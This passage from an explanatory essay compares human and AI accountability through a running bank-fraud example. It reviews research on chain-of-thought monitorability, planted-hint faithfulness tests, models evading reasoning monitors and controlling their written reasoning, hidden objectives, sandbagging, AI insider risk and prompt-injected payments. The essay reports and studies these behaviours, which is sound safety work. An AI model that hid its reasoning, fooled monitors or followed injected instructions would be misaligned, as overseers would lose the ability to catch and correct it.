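People will also give reasons for choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

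Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) when the face they had chosen was replaced with the one they had rejected. Adding the swaps they claimed in a later interview to have noticed raised the share to at most 26%. In most other cases, they explained the choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones for real choices. Some explanations given after a swap could not have been true, because they praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others fitted only the original choice, which suggests that they partly reflected the real reason.

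*Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* reports the same effect in an experiment in which 100 people detected at most 37.2% of the swaps. When people missed a swap, 62% of their answers were consistent with their initial preferences and 20% implied that those preferences had changed significantly.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspect that many participants notice a swap and keep quiet. In two computer-based experiments with 64 people, they swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices and measured pupil size, since pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant had reported the swap. When told about the swaps afterwards and asked which ones they had seen, participants often said they had noticed swaps they hadn't reported. Grassi and colleagues call this evidence conclusive. The pupil data alone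 probably don't settle the matter, since pupils may react to something a person hasn't consciously noticed, and people who have just learned of a trick may overstate how much they saw.

Neither interpretation is reassuring for a supervisor. Participants either missed the swaps and invented reasons without knowing it, or noticed and knowingly defended a choice that was not theirs, perhaps because objecting felt awkward, even though they had no job at stake. A supervisor who pulled the wrong payment from the file might also hear a fluent defence of it.

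### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Despite all this, people feel they understand human decisions better than machine decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested how much of that feeling remains after people try to explain the decisions. In each of three experiments, they asked about 400 online respondents how well they understood the way a professional or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, and the other half first had to explain the decision process in detail. The average ratings were as follows.

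| Decision | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant is, from a video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered ratings for humans much more than for algorithms. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19.

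Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection, because people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that another person does the same. In one experiment, they told some respondents that judging a defendant's risk is easy for ordinary people, and others that it is very difficult. Those told it was easy overrated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those told it was difficult. What respondents were told made no significant difference to how much they overrated their understanding of the algorithm. In another experiment, asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist reduced the illusion from 1.06 points to 0.36.

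These results concern lay people's sense of understanding, so they do not show that humans and algorithms are equally opaque. Projection can also be accurate. A supervisor who once did the clerk's job may guess well how a familiar supplier's name affects the clerk, but she should trust the same guess much less about the bank's AI agent.

### Whether to demand more of machines

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that if people's explanations are this unreliable, it may be unfair to demand better ones from machines. The argument has roughly these steps.

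1. People often do not know what caused their decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards are often rationalisations.
2. Others still accept such reasons as a justification and do not ask to inspect anybody's brain.
3. AI systems can offer explanations of the same kind that are about as faithful.
4. Anyone who demands more of an AI system is therefore applying a double standard.

The explanations they favour treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. The bank would tell its customer that the agent took the supplier's familiar name as proof that the new account was genuine. It would not need to hand over the model's weights, which the customer could not use. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) reports that Zerilli later added a test. An explanation should let people predict the system's outputs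 at least as accurately as a human decision-maker's explanations let them predict that person's decisions.

One reply is that such reasons are of little use when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail. Suppose a software update makes the agent read only the first six digits of an eight-digit account number, so that it mistakes the fraudster's account for the supplier's. "It believed this was the usual account" would be a correct explanation, but it would not help anyone repair the fault, which requires knowing how the system is built. This may not strictly be a double standard, since a bank whose clerk kept misreading digits would also stop asking for his reasons and have his eyes tested. But engineers can take software apart, while an employer can examine an employee only so far, and the employee has a claim to privacy. The same principle therefore leads to heavier demands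 on the machine.

An explanation can also sound right when designers have built a system to predict the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a program that helped US health systems select patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underrated their needs. A patient told that her expected need for care was low would have had no reason to doubt it. To find the fault, the researchers had to know what the program predicted and compare its scores with the health of many patients.

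In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that AI systems are as transparent as people, but denies that holding them to a stricter standard would therefore be a double standard. He thinks the danger lies in the processes we can't see. Human mental processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so we know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and their makers train them on different data for different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that carries out an instruction in a catastrophic way that no person would consider. His more ordinary example is discrimination, where an AI system may develop new forms of prejudice and new ways of hiding them, whereas human prejudice is predictable.

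Hill offers no measurements, and his point about uniformity needs qualifying. Copies of one model are more alike than any two clerks, so the bank can learn a lot about all its agents by testing one, but it cannot assume that next year's model will fail in the same situations.

Peters challenges the third step of the argument instead. He argues that when people give a reason, they commit themselves to it, and others criticise them if they do not act accordingly. A recruiter who says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience invites criticism if she ignores experience in later decisions. Even an invented reason can become a real one in this way. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, participants who had defended the swapped face tended to pick it when they saw the pair again. In a study of political attitudes, false feedback led people to defend the opposite of the view they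 had expressed, and many still held the new view a week later.

The explanation programs that Peters discusses have no such effect. They are separate models that approximate an opaque system, for instance by varying its inputs and recording how its outputs change, and their explanations do not alter that system. Such a program might cite a defendant's age when the system relies on ethnicity, and the error would persist until a programmer corrected it.

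Today's agents fit this description less well because the same model both acts and explains, and it reads its earlier text as it continues. A stated reason could therefore influence later steps in the same task, but it would not affect how the agent handles the next customer's payment unless the deployer stored it or the developer trained the model on it. Experiments on models are needed to test whether the stated reason matches what the model is doing.

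Peters concedes he knows of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions. His argument also concerns future conduct. If the clerk invents a good rule to excuse the £48,000 payment and then follows it, later customers will be safer, but the bank will still have a false account of how this customer lost the money.

### What audits and monitoring change

People are more likely to keep to a stated rule if somebody checks. In an experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken measured how much difference checking makes in just over 600 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to build a road with public money and ordinarily faced about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly selected some villages to be told, before work began, that an audit was certain. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from the surface to estimate how much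 material the builders had used. Olken's team used these estimates, along with local prices and wages, to estimate what each road had cost, and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent.

The gap between the two figures was somewhat more than a quarter of spending in villages that did not expect an audit, and about eight percentage points smaller in villages that did. The threat of an audit therefore reduced theft by roughly a third, a large effect for an announcement, but most of the theft continued.

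Becker's formula may explain why. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% would multiply the expected penalty by 25 if every audit of a dishonest village led to punishment. But an auditor who finds missing receipts often cannot prove that anyone stole, so the chance of punishment rises much less than the chance of an audit. Officials could also benefit by getting relatives hired, which is harder for an auditor to object to than a false invoice. In villages that expected an audit, more of the project officials' relatives got jobs building the road.

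In the same experiment, Olken also had villagers invited to meetings where officials had to account for the spending. More people attended, but on average the missing share hardly changed. These meetings resemble Bovens's forum, but the villagers lacked the engineers' measurements and had little power to punish anyone.

The evidence on routine monitoring at work is less encouraging. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Ravid and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies on electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record or analyse what employees do, such as software that logs calls or keystrokes. Across 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers, they found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. It slightly increased stress, whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and intruded less.

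The officials in Olken's study overcharged deliberately, so they could choose to do it less, and the auditors were looking for something specific. Much workplace monitoring measures output, which workers may be unable to raise by trying harder, and an average over many jobs can hide cases where monitoring helps. The findings on self-knowledge suggest another reason why monitoring may not improve work. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people would try to correct for influences such as an item's position if they knew about them. If a familiar name sways the clerk without his noticing, he won't know to correct for it, even if he knows he is being watched. But he can decide to telephone the customer, and he is more likely to do so if auditors look for a record of the call. Monitoring probably helps most when the employer has turned careful work into a specific step that someone can check.

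### Human and AI insiders

A bank must also guard against employees who mean harm. Personnel security means deciding whom to trust with access and watching them afterwards. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) ask how much of it would apply to AI systems. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person".

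An employer vetting a new clerk checks his identity, criminal record, education and work history, and perhaps asks about debts that would expose him to pressure. None of these checks applies directly to a model, but Martin and Mercer suggest rough equivalents. A developer's published description of a model could serve as a CV, the training data are a little like a person's past associations, and test results give some idea of competence and honesty. Models have no criminal records, but a public body could keep them. Only testing is easier with an AI system than with a person, because the system never tires and an employer can run many automated tests quickly.

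A check that finds no problem soon goes out of date, for both people and AI systems. Most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. An AI system may also change after deployment if someone edits its standing instructions, the developer updates the model, or an attacker hides instructions in the text it reads. Hidden instructions can redirect the system in the middle of a task, while an employee usually takes time to become disaffected.

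Supervisors hope to notice warning signs in people, but Martin and Mercer report that practitioners are still struggling to find reliable ones. Traits such as narcissism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. It is even less clear what to look for in AI systems. With people, colleagues have years of experience of how others normally behave, and many organisations give them a confidential channel for reporting a change.

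Loyalty is harder to compare. An AI system does not resent its manager or complain about its hours, so it lacks some familiar motives for betrayal. It also has no friends at the bank who might make it hesitate. Martin and Mercer speculate that telling a model it is a happy and loyal employee might help. The wording of instructions does affect what models do, but an outsider who gets his own text in front of the model can try the same thing. Martin and Mercer also point out that training a model to follow instructions tends to make it easier to manipulate. In their account, deterrence has to work on the people who might plant or subvert an AI insider.

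AI systems have less physical reach than people. They cannot pocket a document or cut a cable, although they may affect machinery through control systems, and Martin and Mercer expect robots to narrow the difference. But AI systems also work faster, which can make misuse harder to catch. A clerk who copies customer files has to find and open them, so colleagues have some chance of noticing. An agent may already have access to far more files and can go through them before anybody looks. Employees tend to accumulate access as they change roles, whereas an agent might gain it by telling a manager that it needs more to finish its work.

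All copies of a model share its flaws, so a fraudster who finds a weakness that testing missed can use it at every branch of a bank on the same day. A bank that employs a hundred clerks has some protection because the clerks differ. Martin and Mercer propose using models from several vendors to check one another, which would restore part of that protection.

Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI systems. In a shorter RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, they write that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. The best human insiders may never be found, so employers tend to underestimate how many there are. A bank cannot say what share of disloyal employees got through its vetting, so it has no reliable human detection rate against which to judge its monitoring of AI agents.

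## Experiments on reading a model's written reasoning

A supervisor can ask a clerk for his reasons only after the clerk has acted, and the answer may be a guess. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. If the bank's agent writes that the supplier's name looks familiar and that it will therefore accept the new account number, a monitor can read this while the £48,000 is still in the customer's account. The monitor doesn't have to interpret the model's weights, so reading the chain of thought seems to get around the problem of opacity, but only if the text is connected to what the model then does.

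### Why a model may need to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from competing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the case for reading a model's written reasoning. It argues from the design of Transformers, which nearly all leading models use. To produce each word or part of a word, a Transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers of calculation. A result from a high layer cannot return to a lower one unless the model writes it down and then reads its own text as it continues. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. People can usually read this text because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary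 senses.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. Models also have a propensity to do so, meaning that they often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Propensity gives weaker assurance, since a model could stop doing this.

The text can also be surprisingly explicit about misbehaviour. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding good final answers and leave the reasoning ungraded, so it can contain things that they would penalise in an answer. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models have written "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A bank that read the second of these in time could stop the transfer.

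The argument from necessity is weak for a payment like the one in the bank example. Recognising a supplier's name and approving a payment takes little reasoning, so an agent could probably do it without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues accept that some harmful acts don't require written reasoning, and that such acts may become more common as people trust AI systems with more important tasks. They think the most serious harms, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead and avoiding detection, probably require written reasoning. Even then, a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning.

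They also warn that developers could easily lose the advantage of being able to read a model's reasoning. Models may drift away from readable English if developers greatly expand training that rewards only correct answers. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Even grading only the answers may affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could let models carry out long calculations without writing any of them down.

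Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to test how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the model. They make no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company that feared embarrassment or lawsuits might then train the reasoning to look safe.

### Planting a hint

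A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't check this against the model's computation, so they add something that could influence the answer and see whether the text mentions it, following the same logic as the stocking survey. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

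*Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, modelled on an earlier study by Anthropic. One is a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, for example, and another refers to an answer the model supposedly gave before. A third reorders the options so that the target answer always comes first. Two place the answer in what looks like the question's metadata or the grading system. The last is a claim that someone got the answer through unauthorised access to the answer key.

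Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned hints they had used to reach their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

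Both models are now old, and some later results look much better. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights and collected 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. The reasoning therefore mentioned the hint in almost 88% of cases, but an auditor who saw only the answers would have missed it in about two thirds. This is a strong reason for deployers to keep the chain of thought in their logs.

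It is harder to say whether models have become more honest. *Lie to Me* notes that its hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may make models follow and mention them more often. Results also vary a lot between models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial systems on medical questions. When hinted towards a wrong answer, the systems gave that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of those cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

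The hint test has critics. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed, in a paper at the language-processing conference ACL, that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For instance, a model that has read that the answer is C might examine C first and find a decent argument for it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

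*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also rejects the strictest standard, arguing that no chain of thought can or should reflect every detail of a model's computation. Its own standard is whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought which key factors influenced the answer. The paper still reports failures by this standard in cases where the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. This supports the worry that a model may have to write out some of its reasoning but still leave out a key factor.

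### True reasons and useful warnings

The agent's chain of thought must be a true account if the bank uses it to tell the customer why the money went to a fraudster, but to stop the next fraud, the bank only needs the text to differ between good and bad payments in a way a monitor can detect.

A text can serve one purpose and fail the other. Suppose the agent approves the fraudulent payment and 300 honest ones because each supplier's name matches an earlier payee, and it gives that reason each time. The account is true, but a monitor can't use it to pick out the fraud. If the agent instead writes long, false justifications only for payments where something looks odd, the customer can't learn its reasons from them, but their length alone would be a useful warning. Of the five functions of monitoring, obtaining reasons therefore depends on faithfulness, while observing the act in time to stop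 it depends on monitorability.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete thing to measure than faithfulness. It proposes two inexpensive checks. A language model judges how easy the reasoning is to follow (legibility) and how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is written out (coverage). These checks are only proxies, since a clear and complete text could still mislead a monitor.

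### Scoring what a monitor can detect

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed measuring monitorability directly. In their tests, one model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, describes three kinds of test.

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
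- In a process test, only a few routes lead to a solution, as when a mathematical problem requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can check some fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

Intervention tests need extra care because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it chooses option B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 runs with one. The hint seems to account for about 50 of the 70, but researchers can't tell which 50. They therefore have to estimate the hint's effect from many runs, and the estimate is of little use if the hint hardly changes the model's answers. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI left out results where fewer than 10% of instances showed a detectable effect.

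The usual score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the product of two rates, which in the terms used here gives:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

The bank's monitor, at 90% and 1%, scores 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. A monitor that flags every payment scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags none scores 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags payments by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

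The score does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. The bank's more sensitive setting, with a 100% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, scores higher (1 × 0.95 = 0.95), although only one in 51 of its alerts would be a real fraud. A developer can reasonably use g-mean² to compare two models on the same tests, but the bank would still have to work out what share of its own alerts would be real.

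Outsiders can run most of these tests because the OpenAI team, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), released most of the datasets and the code for the score in April. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the released tests on a model that refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one word after another, and found it about as monitorable as the corresponding ordinary model. On the one outcome-property test available, the model never misbehaved, so the test could not measure how well a monitor would catch misbehavior.

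### Actions, reasoning or both

OpenAI tested monitors that could read a model's reasoning, its actions or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that could read only the actions, and longer reasoning generally made the monitor's task easier.

Reading a model's reasoning helps more with some kinds of misconduct than with others. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without it. If the bank's agent deleted every customer record, for example, the deletion alone would show that something was wrong. Actions are less informative when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. A model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be holding back, and its actions could be identical in both cases. The agent's approval of the £48,000 payment would also look the same whether it had misjudged the message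 or followed an instruction the fraudster had hidden in it.

Business Today reports that OpenAI monitors both reasoning and actions in its deployment of Astra, and that OpenAI claims its expanded monitoring would have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face (*OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

More text does not always help a monitor, however. In a simulated security exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a monitor and read records in which its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. According to Exame, it missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose how many records this comparison covered or explain why the monitor did worse.

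One possible explanation is that a monitor, like a human supervisor, can accept a plausible excuse. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. It had little choice of monitor, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. A bank's auditor would probably object to a similar requirement to use staff supplied by the bank. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

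The monitor that saw the reasoning may also have raised fewer false alarms, so the miss rates alone do not show which arrangement was better. A cautious deployer could have one monitor judge the actions alone and a second read the reasoning, and investigate if either raised an alarm. An excuse in the reasoning could then not cancel an alarm about the actions, but staff would have more alarms to check.

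### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers push a model to evade its monitors. Astra sometimes evaded them, and OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

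The system card also reports a decrease in tests where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. When the monitor had only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two, one about a patient's opinion in health questions and the other about destructive actions. In those two tests, the planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent, much as the shoppers praised the knit of their stockings.

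When the monitor had only the actions and final answers, Astra scored higher than Sol. In the test with the patient's opinion, this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers acknowledged the opinion more often. When the monitor had access to everything, it still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest roughly a tenfold increase in the length of task it can manage this way. Fewer tasks now require a written plan, which weakens the argument that chains of thought should be readable because models need to write out their reasoning.

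Astra is also much better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. Researchers test this by giving a model a problem and a harmless rule about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lower case. A model that cannot follow such a rule probably cannot disguise its reasoning from a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented widespread failure on this test as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking at a length of 10,000 characters.

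Six months later, that reassurance no longer held. When chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in controlling them in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. These rates are not directly comparable with the March figure because longer chains are harder to control. In one example, the testers told Astra to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so in that case the text described none of the computation that produced the answer.

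The ability to follow such rules is only an indirect sign of danger. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models depended on the rule and the test. Inc. Russia reports that in a later OpenAI study, models with more control were not always better at evading monitors.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examined how models become able to reason without writing and to control their chain of thought. Models that predict text better can reason more without writing, and some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase control over the chain of thought, and so can training on text generated by other models. In the March research, reinforcement learning had reduced control,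 but that pattern did not last. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The newest model appears to continue the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's report on those models, relays the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than its predecessor in some tests, though monitors given both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts.

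Further training may reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The method does not use a monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for instance through compression. Those were research models with known defects, and it is not yet known whether the method works as well on a model like Astra, where OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the loss.

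### Who decides how readable a model is

OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease because other tests found it more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. The company considers a model's disposition to behave well the main safeguard and monitoring an additional layer. These priorities are defensible, but developers judge a model's disposition partly by reading its reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, they also lose some of the evidence that the model is safe with less monitoring.

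According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

But competition may push developers toward models that are harder to monitor. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which matters to a company that handles millions of requests. A model's architecture can also make monitoring harder. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more calculation before it writes the next word. Several safety experts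 told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. Finding out what an agent was doing is harder when it can't be monitored. But the length of a model's reasoning, its architecture and its training depend on decisions by identifiable people at the developer, who can measure how those decisions affect monitorability before release. If a bank's monitor misses a fraud because the agent wrote nothing down, a court could ask the developer what its tests had shown and why it released the model anyway.

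## Experiments that inspect a model's internals, rerun it or test it unawares

An AI agent's developer can examine it in ways that no employer can examine a clerk, even when the agent writes nothing down before it approves a payment. The developer can copy the model, give each copy the same file and compare the results. An employer can't do this with a clerk, who can't be copied and will remember the first file when he sees the second. The developer can also record any number the model computes on the way to a decision. If the developer has kept earlier versions of the weights, it can restore them and find out when a behavior first appeared.

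### Rerunning a decision

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model refuses Aisha Rahman, who suspects that her name counted against her. The bank runs her application 1,000 times as she submitted it and 1,000 times under the name Emily Clarke, with the same income, debts and address. A language model's output is partly random, so the decisions vary between runs. The model approves Rahman in 540 runs and Clarke in 620.

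To judge whether luck could explain this gap of 8 percentage points, the bank calculates the standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance:

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The gap is more than three times as large. If the name made no difference, a gap of this size would occur in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. Nothing else differed between the two sets of runs, so the name must have changed the chance of approval for this application. The bank could never prove this about a loan officer. Researchers who study discrimination by people send matched applications to many employers, which shows the average effect across employers but not what one of them would have done with the same file under another name.

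The experiment doesn't show why the name mattered. The model may have linked it to an ethnic group or a religion, or it may have reacted to something else, such as how rarely the name occurs in its training text. Trying fifty names from each of several groups would narrow this down. The experiment also doesn't establish that Rahman lost her loan because of her name. The model refused her 460 times and Clarke 380 times, so the name accounts for about one in six of her refusals, but as with the planted hints, nobody can tell which ones. Even finding no gap wouldn't prove that the bank treated her fairly, since her postcode might carry the same information as her name. The bank can run the experiment only if it kept her exact application and the standing instructions, and still has access to the same version of the model.

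In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated experiments of this kind. In one case, Google's model Gemma told a user that a piece of code would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs. When an AI investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. A complete investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost one or two dollars.

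Thirty runs are enough to detect an effect that large, but not the one in Rahman's case, because the standard error would have been about 13 points. Karvonen and colleagues treat any change of 15 points or less as no effect. That threshold may be reasonable for finding the cause of a coding error, but a regulator looking for discrimination would need many more runs.

They also tested whether models know more about their own behaviour than an outsider could learn. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's. The outside model did as well as the one predicting its own answers. In the experiments on choosing homes and films, by contrast, people knew something about their own choices that paid observers could not infer. If the result holds for larger models, the bank has little reason to ask the model about Rahman's name when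 it can run the experiment.

Researchers can also use reruns to test an auditor. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a design in which GPT-6 Astra has to find flaws that researchers planted in medical prediction models. Its only tool is a calculator that returns the audited model's predictions. Because the researchers know where the flaws are, they can count the ones the auditor misses. They also logged every call and checked whether the auditor had tried to look inside the calculator instead of querying it.

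### Probes and features

A rerun shows that an input affects the answer, but not what happens in between. To study that, researchers read a model's activations, the values that its units pass on as it processes a text. The 0.81 in the earlier example is an activation, and each layer of a large model produces thousands of them for every word or part of a word.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these values. To build one that detects suspected fraud, the bank's developer would do roughly the following.

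1. Collect several hundred payment requests known to be fraudulent and several hundred known to be honest.
2. Run the model on each and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract the honest average from the fraudulent one. The result is a direction that points from "honest" to "fraudulent".
4. Score each new request by how far its activations lie along that direction, and flag it if the score passes a threshold.
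5. Measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate on requests that played no part in training.

With only two activations, the fraudulent average might be (0.9, 0.2) and the honest one (0.3, 0.4). Subtracting the honest average from the fraudulent one gives a direction of (0.6, −0.2). A new request with activations (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42. The probe flags the request because its score is above 0.30, the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

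This probe may have learned something other than fraud. If most of the fraudulent examples sounded urgent, it may detect urgency. Even a probe that does detect fraud shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, and checking whether the model's decisions change.

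Feature analysis can find things that researchers didn't think to look for, which a probe can't do. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions. They then label each item based on the texts in which it is most active, for example "requests to change bank details". When the model processes a new payment, they can list the active items and read their labels. The training is expensive, and each label is a person's or another model's interpretation of the examples.

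Such methods can recover information that a model does not state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a user asks a model, "Just between us, what's my gender?" The model has learned to keep the answer secret and refuses to give it, but its activations during the refusal point strongly to "female". The auditor had some advance information about what kind of secret to look for, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would lack.

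### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which tested whether human auditors could find a model's hidden objective. The researchers trained a model to believe that the automated graders used in training had certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and to cater to those biases while hiding that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

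The result is encouraging for auditors who get full access, but it comes from only four teams. The successful teams searched the training data as well as analysing features and questioning the model, so their success does not show how much reading the internals contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested the sets of tools separately. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten suspicions after each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

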